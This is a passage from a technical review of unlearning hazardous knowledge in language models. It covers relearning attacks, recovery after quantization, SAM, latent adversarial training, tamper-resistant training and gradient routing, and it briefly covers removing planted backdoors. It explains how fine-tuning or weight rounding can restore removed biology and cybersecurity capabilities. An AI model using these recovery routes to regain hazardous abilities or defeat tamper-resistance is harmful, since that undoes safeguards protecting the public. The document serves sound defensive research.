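After gentle updates, the model seemed to have lost most of its abilities, but its internal structure was largely intact and relearning restored them all. Larger updates changed the structure throughout the model and relearning failed, but the model had also lost the abilities it was supposed to keep. Xu and colleagues define the proper goal as irreversible forgetting confined to the forget set, and none of their methods achieved it in these runs.

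A model that resists relearning may simply be broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured internal change separately for hazardous and general content in 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Versions that had changed mainly on hazardous content regained a lot of accuracy, including 27 points for RMU. Versions that had also changed greatly on general content regained little, because their general behaviour had collapsed.

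### Why unseen facts return together

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why retraining on some facts restores others. They split Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set into principal components, a few of which accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed these dominant components and left the many minor ones nearly untouched.

For each component, they measured how much of the change relearning reversed:

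recovery ratio = (value after unlearning − value after relearning) ÷ (value after unlearning − original value).

If the value along a component is 10 originally, 2 after unlearning and 9 after relearning, the ratio is −7/−8, or about 0.88. The ratio was often above 0.9 for dominant components and much lower for minor ones.

Their theory predicts this. Under simplifying assumptions, after *T* steps of relearning,

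recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−*k*·*s*²·*T*),

where *s*² is the component's variance and *k* is a constant. Suppose *k*·*s*² is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one. After 30 steps, relearning has reversed 95% of the change in the first and 3% of the change in the second. Many facts share the dominant components, so retraining on a few facts repairs them for all the others. Minor components carry details specific to each example, and other examples give little information about how to restore them.

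If this is right, unlearning should last longer when it acts on the minor components. Xiao and colleagues tested this by taking a method that already resisted relearning fairly well and leaving the dominant components out of its loss. On cybersecurity, relearning then raised the score by 5.7 points, down from 17.0. About half of that reduction arose because the altered method had removed less to begin with. The score after relearning fell from 37.2 to 31.6, which is a real but smaller improvement.

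In this theory, a single change hides many facts, so undoing it reveals them all at once. This resembles the earlier example in which ten neurons carried one shared signal, and changing the shared direction affected everything that depended on it. The theory doesn't involve duplicate copies.

### Recovery after compression

Knowledge can also return with no retraining at all. Developers often compress language models by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. With *N* bits per weight, the spacing between these values is

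Δ = (largest weight in the group) ÷ 2^(*N*−1).

If the largest weight is 0.8 and *N* is 4, then Δ is 0.1. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Both values round to 0.3, so compression erases the change. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the two values stay distinct.

Changes this small are typical of unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that three common unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001 to protect the model's other abilities, while the pretraining of Llama 3 8B used a peak of 0.0003. Zhang and colleagues made models unlearn news articles or the Harry Potter books, using methods that included a retain term. On average, the models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after compression to 4 bits.

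*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller but still large effect on the news articles. Its unlearned versions of LLaMA2-7B kept about 13% of the original knowledge before compression and 54% after. The paper attributes the increase to sharpness, arguing that unlearning moves the model into a narrow region of weights where it fails on the forget set, and that rounding the weights pushes it out again.

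If rounding restores the original weights, it should also undo the damage that unlearning did to retained knowledge. If rounding only disturbs a delicate state, there is less reason to expect an improvement. In Wang and colleagues' results, compression raised the score on retained knowledge in five of six settings, for example from 33.3 to 48.8 for one version of NPO. In the sixth, the model had collapsed and its score stayed at zero. Of the two explanations, a return towards the original weights fits these results better, though sharpness could also contribute.

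Both studies used models that had learned the articles or books through fine-tuning, so knowledge from pretraining might respond differently.

### Three explanations of fast recovery

The results so far could have three causes. Unlearning may suppress knowledge that is still in the weights. It may destroy one copy of the knowledge and leave others. Or it may destroy the knowledge completely, and the model then quickly relearns it using related knowledge it kept.

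The second explanation also has to assume that unlearning either left the surviving copies too weak to determine the output or blocked them. If a surviving copy still worked, the model would have kept answering correctly. The table compares the predictions.

| | Suppression | Surviving copies | Quick learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts absent from the retraining | Return together if one change blocked them all | Return if retraining strengthens surviving copies in general | Stay lost unless the model can infer them |
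| A model that never had the knowledge | Gains little | Gains little | Gains about as much as the unlearned model |
| Inside the weights | The original store is intact | The original store is damaged but others remain | Every store is damaged and retraining builds a new one |

Quick learning does not explain the evidence well. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned the invented birthdays, its accuracy on birthdays left out of the retraining reached only 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

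Chen and colleagues provide a stronger control, a model that had never seen the facts the other models unlearned. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 models on facts about invented authors, then made them unlearn some of the facts. Next, they briefly fine-tuned every model on a mixture of forgotten and retained facts. The table shows how much of the forgotten material they could extract before and after this last fine-tuning, with higher scores meaning more.

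| Model | Never saw the facts | Gradient ascent | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.064 → 0.071 | 0.086 → 0.401 | 0.126 → 0.331 | 0.105 → 0.742 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.064 → 0.082 | 0.120 → 0.497 | 0.082 → 0.281 | 0.054 → 0.755 |

The control barely changed, even though the fine-tuning mixture included forgotten facts. The fine-tuning was evidently too brief to teach these facts from scratch, so the unlearned models must have kept something that the control lacked. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found the same ordering with Llama 2, where a model retrained without the facts resisted relearning most.

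*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that in models that had undergone unlearning with relatives of RMU, fine-tuning on samples from either biology or cybersecurity restored knowledge of the other subject as well. This is hard to explain as new learning, because biology questions can't teach a model much about hacking. Fine-tuning on them could, however, undo a change that blocked both subjects.

It is less clear whether completely unrelated training has the same effect. *Beyond Forgetting* found that irrelevant samples did not restore the knowledge, but Xu and colleagues found that unrelated text restored their models' internal structure about as well as the forget set did. Both results are compatible with suppression, since unrelated training might disrupt some kinds of suppression but not others.

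Suppression is harder to distinguish from surviving copies, because both predict that the unlearned model will recover faster than the control. The internal evidence favours suppression, because it suggests that unlearning barely changes the original store of knowledge, in which case recovery doesn't depend on a second copy. The value vectors that Hong and colleagues examined had hardly changed, most support for the answers survived in the neurons that Yang and colleagues studied, and rounding away small weight changes restored much of the knowledge.

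Copies could still contribute, because none of these studies tested for them. A direct test would be to find the components that produced an answer before unlearning, ablate them in the relearned model and check whether the model still gives the answer. If it does, relearning has restored the answer through other components.

Quick learning during retraining may explain more of the apparent recovery for real capabilities than for separate facts. Deeb and Roger chose facts that give no clue to one another, and note that their test does not suit a skill such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with others. Retraining a model on related laboratory material might both remove a block and teach the model something new. The best control would be a similar model that never had the hazardous knowledge because it was trained on filtered data.

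### Does fast recovery depend on robustness training?

Most of these results come from Llama and Qwen models, whose developers, as noted earlier, report no dropout or often switch it off. Fast recovery therefore doesn't require dropout. This conclusion relies only on the Llama and Qwen results, not those for Yi or Zephyr.

Adversarial training is harder to rule out, because developers usually apply it after pretraining and several of the studies used chat versions of models. But it can't have made copies of the facts about invented authors, because researchers added those facts after that training, by ordinary fine-tuning, and the facts still came back after unlearning.

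These studies don't show whether robustness training affects recovery, because none of them compared models that differed only in dropout, weight noise or adversarial training. Comparing how much accuracy models recover might also miss an effect, because ordinary models already recover nearly all of it and leave little room for a more redundant model to score higher. Researchers would do better to measure how much retraining each model needs. For example, if an ordinary model needed 40 steps to regain half of its lost accuracy and a model trained with dropout needed 20, dropout would have made recovery twice as fast, even if both eventually reached 95%.

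They should also test recovery after compression, because it could give the opposite result. Unlearning should need larger weight changes in a flatter model, and larger changes are more likely to survive rounding. Compressing such a model might therefore be less likely to restore the removed knowledge.

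## Robustness training applied to the removal itself

Robustness training teaches a model to maintain a behaviour when something disturbs it, and that behaviour can be a failure to answer. If a developer uses this training while removing a capability, the model may keep failing on hazardous questions even after someone fine-tunes it. Several such methods slow relearning, but the strongest tests suggest that they do not stop it.

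### Flattening the loss around the unlearned model

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* uses sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) during unlearning. Let *F*(*w*) be a forget loss that is low when the model has forgotten, such as the NPO loss, and let *R*(*w*) be the ordinary loss on the retain set. Training minimizes

maximum of *F*(*w* + *e*), for all changes *e* no longer than ρ, + λ · *R*(*w*).

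The change *e* represents a relearning attack. For small ρ, the first term is about *F*(*w*) + ρ‖*g*‖, where *g* is the gradient of *F*. Suppose two unlearned models both have a forget loss of 1, but the gradient has length 50 in one and 5 in the other. If ρ is 0.01, this term is about 1.5 for the first model and 1.05 for the second. Training therefore favours the second model, in which an attacker's first small step would recover less.

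The researchers made Zephyr 7B unlearn biology with NPO, then fine-tuned it on a few samples from the forget set. They also tried adding random noise to the weights, and averaging the weights from successive points in training (weight averaging). The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scores about 63% and guessing scores 25%. The last column shows general knowledge before relearning.

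| Unlearning method | No relearning | 20 samples, one pass | 40 samples, one pass | 60 samples, one pass | 20 samples, three passes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% | 42% |
| NPO with random noise | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% | 46% |

SAM delayed recovery, but an attacker could make up for this with a little more data. The SAM model was more accurate after training on 40 samples than the ordinary NPO model was after 20. SAM helped more when the attacker trained repeatedly on the same 20 samples. Three passes then restored about as much as one pass did without SAM. As with the watermarks, training against the worst nearby weights gave more protection than training with random noise, though here random noise also helped.

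These tests on hazardous knowledge stopped at 60 samples or three passes, when the SAM model's accuracy was still rising. Deeb and Roger, by comparison, retrained models on 628 questions for up to six passes. SAM still reduced the recovery of news articles in tests with up to 600 samples, but that model had learned the articles through fine-tuning. SAM also helped when the researchers fine-tuned the biology model on unrelated text, such as mathematics problems, and when they attacked it with jailbreak prompts.

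NPO alone lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by about 14 points, from about 58%, and adding SAM lowered it by another two. RMU kept MMLU at 57%, but even with SAM it resisted relearning less well than NPO with SAM. The researchers attribute this to RMU changing only three layers, while an attacker can retrain every layer. They set the size of SAM's perturbation, ρ, to 0.01, and found that 0.001 gave little protection while 0.1 interfered with the unlearning.

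### Stopping when the model has forgotten enough

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, try to reduce the damage by setting a target for forgetting. Their method minimizes the retain loss on the condition that *L*, the ordinary loss on the forget set, reaches a threshold *T*. A multiplier *m* controls how hard training pushes towards forgetting:

new *m* = the larger of 0 and *m* + μ(*T* − *L*).

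Suppose *T* is 10, μ is 0.1 and *m* starts at 0. If *L* is 4, *m* rises to 0.6. If unlearning then raises *L* to 14, *m* falls to 0.2 at the next step and to 0 at the one after. The method then trains only on the retain set, unless *L* drops below the threshold again.

SAUL also applies SAM to both losses. It calculates the retain loss at the nearby weights where that loss is highest, and the forget loss at the nearby weights where the removed knowledge would be easiest to recover. The model therefore has to meet the forgetting target even after a small weight change that helps the attacker.

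Choi and colleagues tuned several unlearning methods so that Zephyr 7B scored close to chance on biology and cybersecurity questions. The model scored 54.2% on MMLU after SAUL, compared with 58.1% before unlearning and 41.4% after the earlier SAM method. They suggest SAM may do so much damage because it protects forgetting too aggressively.

The settings Choi and colleagues used make this explanation doubtful. They ran the earlier method with a ρ of 0.000005, a twentieth of the value they used for SAUL and 1/2,000 of the value the earlier method's developers chose. Such a small perturbation should add little damage, so something else probably caused most of the loss. The earlier method's developers also reported an MMLU score of about 57% when they combined SAM with RMU, which Choi and colleagues used in this test, although the developers removed only biology.

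In experiments on facts about invented authors, SAM had mixed effects on the knowledge a model kept. The table shows a combined score for that knowledge in a one-billion-parameter Llama model after it forgot 1% or 10% of the authors.

| Version of SAUL | Forgetting 1% | Forgetting 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 72.8 | 76.9 |
| Without SAM | 66.0 | 65.6 |
| Without the forgetting target | 57.3 | 68.7 |
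| Without either | 61.2 | 52.3 |

When unlearning stopped at a forgetting target, SAM helped the model keep more knowledge with both small and large forget sets. Without a target, SAM lowered the score when the forget set was small and raised it when the set was large. SAM's effect therefore varied with the setup, and a rule for when to stop can matter as much as the perturbation.

Choi and colleagues report no relearning test. They also warn that unlearning that withstands small weight changes may not withstand attempts to recover the knowledge. SAUL is therefore evidence that developers can combine SAM and unlearning with modest drawbacks, but not that the removal lasts.

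### Disturbing the activations

An earlier method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's activations instead of its weights (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*). For each hazardous text, the trainer first finds a small change to the activations that makes the model as good as possible at predicting the text, then updates the weights so that the model predicts it poorly despite that change. If unlearning has blocked only one route to the knowledge, the change may expose another, which training can then block too.

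The researchers added latent adversarial training to two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and RMU, on Zephyr 7B. To test relearning, they trained each model on the same two examples for up to 20 steps and recorded its best score. Models unlearned with latent adversarial training regained 59.9% of their lost accuracy on average, compared with 74.7% for those unlearned without it.

These percentages make relearning look slower than it was, because latent adversarial training had removed more accuracy to begin with.

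| Method and questions | After unlearning | After relearning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 points |
| With latent adversarial training | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 points |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 points |
| With latent adversarial training | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 points |

In both comparisons, the adversarially trained model regained at least as many points as the other, and ended lower only because it had started lower. The deeper removal is still useful, but two examples were enough to undo much of it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the unlearned models as surprisingly easy to retrain, and they did not test more relearning than this.

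Adding latent adversarial training to RMU reduced general performance slightly, lowering scores by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 on AGIEval, a test based on human exams. Adding it to gradient ascent raised both scores.

In the same study, Sheshadri and colleagues removed backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off. They knew roughly what the harmful responses looked like but did not use the true triggers. Instead, they disturbed the models' activations to bring out harmful responses and trained the models to give harmless ones anyway.

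In one of the five models, responses to triggered prompts originally had an average safety score of −7.0. Ordinary training on preferred responses raised this to −1.3, and adding latent adversarial training raised it to 2.8. The method worked well on all five models and lowered MMLU scores by less than a point. Gan and colleagues had protected a planted watermark response by training classifiers to give it under disturbance. Sheshadri and colleagues used similar training to help remove a planted behaviour, by training models not to give the planted response.

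### Rehearsing the attack

SAM and latent adversarial training simulate one small disturbance, while a real attacker fine-tunes a model for many steps. Tamper-resistant training simulates the fine-tuning itself. In its general form, it minimizes

average of *F*(*A*(*w*)) over simulated attacks *A* + λ · *R*(*w*),

where *A*(*w*) is the set of weights that an attack produces from *w*. The developer judges forgetting after the attack and then adjusts the weights from which the attack started. This takes much more computation than SAM, because each update may require many steps of simulated fine-tuning.

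*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) used this approach to restrict weapons knowledge and protect refusals. The paper reported that its method was the first to withstand the attacks the researchers tried.

Later testing weakened that claim. *TamperBench* (2026) evaluated a version of the method alongside other defences and found that "no defense in our suite withstands full-strength attacks". It also tuned the defences' settings against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, but even the tuned defences failed against the full-strength attack.

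Tamper-resistance training reduced general abilities more than latent adversarial training did. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the tamper-resistant version of Llama 3 8B lost 13 points with the default settings and 7 after tuning.

A likely reason for the failures is that a developer can train against only some attacks, while an attacker can choose a different learning rate, dataset or number of steps. A new defence therefore needs to be tested by people who search for the attack that works best against it, as well as with the attacks used in its training.

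### Moving the weights further away

Another idea is to push the unlearned weights far from the original ones, so that an attacker has to change them more to restore the originals. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, listed in the survey *SoK* (2026), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) propose regularizing the weights to make unlearning resist tampering. The idea addresses a known weakness of common unlearning methods, which can change weights so little that compression rounds the changes away.

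A large change to a model's weights may not remove hazardous knowledge. If a developer swaps two neurons in the same layer along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network's weights may end up far from their original values, but its outputs stay exactly the same. The weights have to move in directions that affect the hazardous knowledge and preferably nothing else. Entanglement makes such directions hard to find. When Xu and colleagues used much larger updates, relearning failed, but the model also lost the abilities it was supposed to keep.

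*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a related method that repeatedly mixes the model's weights with random ones, like those of an untrained network. For example, if each mix were 99% current weights and 1% random ones, about 37% of the original weights' contribution would remain after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. Mixing alone would eventually erase everything the model knew, so it has to run alongside training that preserves the model's other abilities.

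The method is designed to give the model a high condition number, which slows gradient descent. In a simple case, the condition number is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the most curved direction, so it makes slow progress in the least curved one. Suppose the step size is set to remove all the error in the most curved direction in one step. Reducing the error in the least curved direction by 99% then takes about 44 steps if the ratio is 10, and about 460 if it is 100.

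This delay would increase the compute an attack needs, but it would not prove that the knowledge is gone. An attacker might also avoid some of the delay by using an optimizer such as AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Comparing the unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge would help show whether anything was left to recover.

### Noise that protects the other abilities

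Adding noise during unlearning can also make relearning faster. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tried to stop unlearned models from failing harmless questions that contain a word from the forget set. When they replaced one wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", the accuracy of Zephyr 7B after RMU fell from 56.8% to 47.3%, while the original model did no worse.

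Their remedy is random noise augmentation (RNA). In RMU's retain term, it adds a small random vector *d* to the original activations *h*₀(*t*), so the term becomes

‖*h*(*t*) − (*h*₀(*t*) + *d*)‖².

This makes the model less sensitive to small shifts in its activations, such as those a stray hazardous word causes. Accuracy on the altered questions rose to 52.3%, while accuracy on the normal questions stayed about the same. On eight other tests of general abilities, scores often changed by less than one percentage point, though one method lost 2.6 points on a test of truthfulness.

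Dang and colleagues tested relearning with 5 to 1,000 samples, a much wider range than in the SAM experiments on hazardous knowledge. Models unlearned with RNA regained hazardous knowledge faster than models unlearned without the added noise. The researchers suggest that RNA flattens the loss around the retained knowledge, which makes further training easier, including relearning. They draw this explanation from an analogy with earlier theory and did not test it directly. RNA trains the model to keep its harmless answers stable, but the added noise does not train it to keep failing on hazardous questions.

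The same study tested nine unlearning methods with 10% dropout at one layer during training. For eight of them, dropout changed accuracy on the hazardous questions by at most 1.5 points. For the ninth, a version of NPO, dropout almost completely prevented the removal. Accuracy after unlearning was 51.9% with dropout and 26.2% without it, compared with 54.4% in the original model.

The researchers used dropout only during unlearning, so it can't have prevented removal by creating copies during pretraining. It may have interfered with this combination of losses, or the settings may have needed adjusting. The other eight methods worked almost normally, so the result is a reason to check dropout settings during unlearning, but it isn't evidence that dropout generally prevents removal.

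### Choosing what to protect, and when

The same effect can protect a behaviour that developers want to keep. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that refusal becomes harder to remove when it is trained under random internal ablation. Robustness training strengthens whatever the training objective rewards while the disturbance is present, whether that is knowledge, refusal or ignorance.

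The order of training therefore matters. Any robustness training during pretraining could protect hazardous knowledge, because the objective rewards the model for predicting hazardous text along with everything else. During unlearning, the objective can instead reward the model for failing on that text, so the same kind of disturbance can help removal. Robustness training aimed only at refusals or harmless answers may leave the hazardous knowledge in place, and RNA shows it can make relearning easier.

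Pretraining and unlearning also differ greatly in scale. A model may learn from trillions of words in pretraining, whereas Choi and colleagues used at most 150 batches of four examples to unlearn hazardous knowledge. Longer unlearning might protect the removal better, but it could also do more damage to the model's other abilities. A developer who wants to use robustness training for removal should therefore apply it during unlearning, so that the model keeps failing on hazardous questions, and then test the result with more fine-tuning than the training simulated.

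## Training that confines knowledge so that it can be cut out

If redundancy makes a capability hard to remove, the capability should be easier to remove from a model that keeps it in one known place. Several research groups have trained models to do this, and the training does make removal cleaner and longer-lasting. But most of the methods control which weights learn from which text, so the results are better evidence that knowing where knowledge is stored makes removal easier than that redundancy makes it harder.

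### Pruning before unlearning

An early approach made the network smaller. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, deleted the 95% of an image classifier's weights that were closest to zero, then made the classifier unlearn some of its CIFAR-10 training images. The table compares the result with an equally sparse classifier retrained without those images. Each figure is the gap between the two classifiers, in percentage points, averaged over four measures: accuracy on the forgotten images, on the remaining training images and on new images, and the share of forgotten images that an attacker mistook for images the classifier had never seen.

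| Unlearning method | One class, full network | One class, pruned | Random 10% of images, full network | Random 10%, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the remaining images | 25.8 | 11.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.1 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Adding targeted noise to the weights | 5.3 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Estimating and subtracting the images' influence | 5.4 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 3.1 |

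Pruning helped in every row of the table. The largest gain went to the weakest method, which only trains on the remaining images and relies on the classifier to forget the rest. With this method, pruning raised the share of images misclassified in the class to be forgotten from 23% to 74%. A retrained classifier misclassifies all of them. Pruning also lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy on new images from 94.8% to 91.8%.

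Jia and colleagues explain the gain by the number of weights, not by redundancy. They show that when gradient ascent removes a single image, the distance between the resulting weights and the retrained ones has an approximate upper bound proportional to

η² · *t* · ‖*w*_t − *w*₀‖ · σ,

where η is the learning rate, *t* is the number of training steps, ‖*w*_t − *w*₀‖ is how far the surviving weights moved during training, and σ is the largest curvature among them. If 100 weights each moved by 0.1, the total distance is 1. If pruning leaves five of them, it is 0.22. The bound shrinks even if every copy of a fact survives. In a toy network whose neurons contribute 1, 1, 0.01 and 0.01 to a fact, pruning the smallest contributions leaves both copies in place.

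The number of weights can't be the whole explanation either. Another pruning method, which alternates between training and pruning, produced equally sparse classifiers, but unlearning was no easier in them. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the method's heavy reliance on the training data, including the images to be forgotten. They did not measure redundancy, so it is unclear whether either pruning method reduced it.

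### Dropout with fixed masks

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, studied pictures with wrong labels, which a classifier can learn only by memorizing. They reset one layer of a trained classifier and retrained that layer on correctly labelled pictures alone. For most layers, the classifier again gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels, even though the layer had been retrained without them. The other layers evidently held enough of the memorized information to reproduce those labels.

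They then used a method called example-tied dropout to gather these memories in one place. Some neurons in each layer stay on for every picture. Each picture also turns on the same few of the remaining neurons each time it comes up. After training, the researchers delete all the neurons in this second group.

Suppose a layer has six neurons, and the first four are always on. In the table, 1 means on and 0 means off.

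| Training step | Ordinary dropout | Example-tied dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Picture A, first pass | 1 0 1 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 0 |
| Picture B, first pass | 1 1 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 1 |
| Picture A, second pass | 0 1 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 0 |

Picture A shows a cat but is labelled "truck". With example-tied dropout, the first pass strengthens each active neuron's connection to "truck" by, say, 0.1. Neuron 6 is off, so its connection doesn't change. Before picture A comes up again, many other cat pictures push neurons 1 to 4 back towards "cat" and undo 90% of the change. Neuron 5 is off for those pictures, so it keeps its full 0.1. After ten passes, its connection to "truck" has reached 1, while the shared neurons' connections are still at about 0.01. Deleting neuron 5 removes almost all of the memory.

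With ordinary dropout, picture A trains different neurons on every pass, and all of those neurons also learn from other pictures, so a developer who wanted to erase the memory of picture A would have no particular group of neurons to remove.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, a classifier trained with example-tied dropout reproduced 99.3% of the wrong labels before the deletion and 3.1% after it. Accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7% on new pictures but fell from 99.9% to 90.8% on the correctly labelled training pictures. Most of the pictures behind that fall were ambiguous, unusual or themselves mislabelled, so the deletion also removed some rare but valid knowledge.

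A comparable classifier with ordinary dropout still memorized 99.5% of the wrong labels, and a sparse one with only 40% of its weights memorized 99.8%. Maini and colleagues did not test how hard it would be to remove the memorized labels from either classifier.

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) extended the idea to language models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. They trained the models on web text and a small number of children's stories that appeared repeatedly. Each text had an identifier that selected its neurons from a common pool, the "sinks". Deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap between the models' loss on the repeated stories and their loss on new ones. The models still predicted new stories about as well as models with standard training. The remaining gap suggests that some memory of the repeated stories was stored in neurons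 outside the pool.

The method needs a consistent identifier for each text. In smaller tests, it tolerated errors in 10% of the identifiers but worked much less well when half were wrong. A dangerous capability would come from many documents, so a developer would have to label texts by subject, which Ghosal and colleagues suggest as future work. They also leave open whether the deletion withstands deliberate attempts to extract the memorized text.

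### Why confining knowledge isn't enough

Ghosal and colleagues first tried a stricter method, in which training on repeated stories updated only one group of neurons and training on all other text updated only the rest. The model learned more slowly than one with standard training. Deleting the first group also made its predictions of new text worse, and this damage grew as training went on.

The damage arises because the two groups of neurons learn while both are active. If an output should be 1 and the removable neurons supply 0.3 of it, the other neurons learn to supply only 0.7. After the deletion, the output is 0.7 on harmless text too, even though hazardous text never changed the remaining neurons.

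Sinks reduce this problem because each one is off most of the time, so the shared neurons can't come to depend on it. Ordinary dropout was also originally meant to prevent such dependence. Preventing it makes deletion cleaner if the general abilities can then function without the removable neurons, but deletion fails if the hazardous capability can.

### Routing the updates

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) controls where a model learns by blocking some of the gradients. In the main unlearning test, the researchers added neurons to a language model with 28 million parameters and trained it on children's stories. When a story mentioned forests or trees, training on selected words changed mainly the added neurons. They then deleted those neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage.

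With every forest story labelled, routing withstood retraining on 64 forest stories no better than RMU, the method that alters activations on hazardous text, after allowing for the model's general loss of quality. Filtering the forest stories out of the training data was more durable than either. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

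In a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, researchers routed 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first raised the loss slightly more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). After the researchers fine-tuned the model on general text and retrained it on two virology examples, the remaining increases were 0.03 for general text and 0.18 for virology. The removal had become selective, but it was much smaller than it first appeared.

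Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by blocking changes to the weights themselves, in every layer. They call this selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. In each layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. Which weight changes they blocked depended on each article's label.

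| Article | Parts active | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the biology weights |
| A random 10% of the other articles | All except the biology parts | Only the other weights |
| The remaining articles | All | All |

The second rule teaches the model to work without the parts the developer will delete. The third lets most text train the whole model normally. After training, the researchers set the biology weights to zero. Then they fine-tuned the model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything.

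| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology text used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million tokens |

Biology made up about 137 million of the 3.7 billion training tokens (3.7%). The RMU model recovered with less than a tenth as many tokens, as one would expect if RMU had mainly blocked the knowledge. The masked model needed about two thirds as many, which is closer to learning the subject again.

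Some of this resistance arose because the masked model was slightly less capable overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match its general ability. The two relearned biology at a similar pace in the later stages. Masking also slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5% to 6%. The models were too small for a meaningful test on WMDP, so the results cover ordinary biology, not hazardous knowledge.

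### How missed documents end up in the right place

Filtering and masking both depend on labels, and labels are never complete. If a filter misses a virology paper, the model learns it like any other text. With routing, the model also trains normally on an unlabelled paper, but much of what it learns can still end up in the removable weights, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

Suppose the right prediction for a hazardous passage is 1, and training on labelled passages has already led the removable neurons to contribute 0.9 of it. The error on an unlabelled passage is then only 0.1. Training adjusts weights roughly in proportion to the error, so the other weights change about a tenth as much as they would without the removable neurons. The removable neurons may also receive a larger share of each adjustment, because they already respond strongly to the subject.

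This kind of training can confine related knowledge that was not labeled. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a model's activations, but that dimension also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Shilov and colleagues measured how much still leaks into the other weights. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unlabelled text contained 144 million, so leakage was

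965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

Leakage is 1 by definition for a filter that missed the same text. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The researchers also measured the updates directly and found that, even without masking, Spanish text changed the removable weights proportionally more than the other weights.

Absorption works only if the removable parts are active when the model trains on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, a design that sends labelled forest stories through one set of neurons and everything else through another. Unlabelled forest stories went through the second set, which learned them, so deleting the first set removed the knowledge only if every forest story had a label.

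### Larger models in 2026

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) report the largest test on hazardous subjects. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and gave each feed-forward layer a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, text on virology always updates the virology module, and in the main experiment it also updates the shared weights half the time. A developer can switch off any combination of modules after training.

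Performance is measured as a share of ordinary training, so a score of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. When every document had the right label, switching off modules in a model with 800 million parameters gave roughly the same scores as training separate models on filtered data. The model with modules switched off also resisted fine-tuning about as well as the separate models, and much better than a model treated with an unlearning method after training. The fine-tuning used about half a million tokens per subject, which is a fairly weak test.

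The researchers also trained a model on general text, froze it, and taught it each hazardous subject through a small removable add-on called a LoRA adapter. This worked as well as the modules when the labels were complete. With only half of the data labelled, the modules did much better, with an average score of 0.60 on subjects that the model was supposed to lack, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Roland and colleagues think absorption explains the difference, but did not test this directly.

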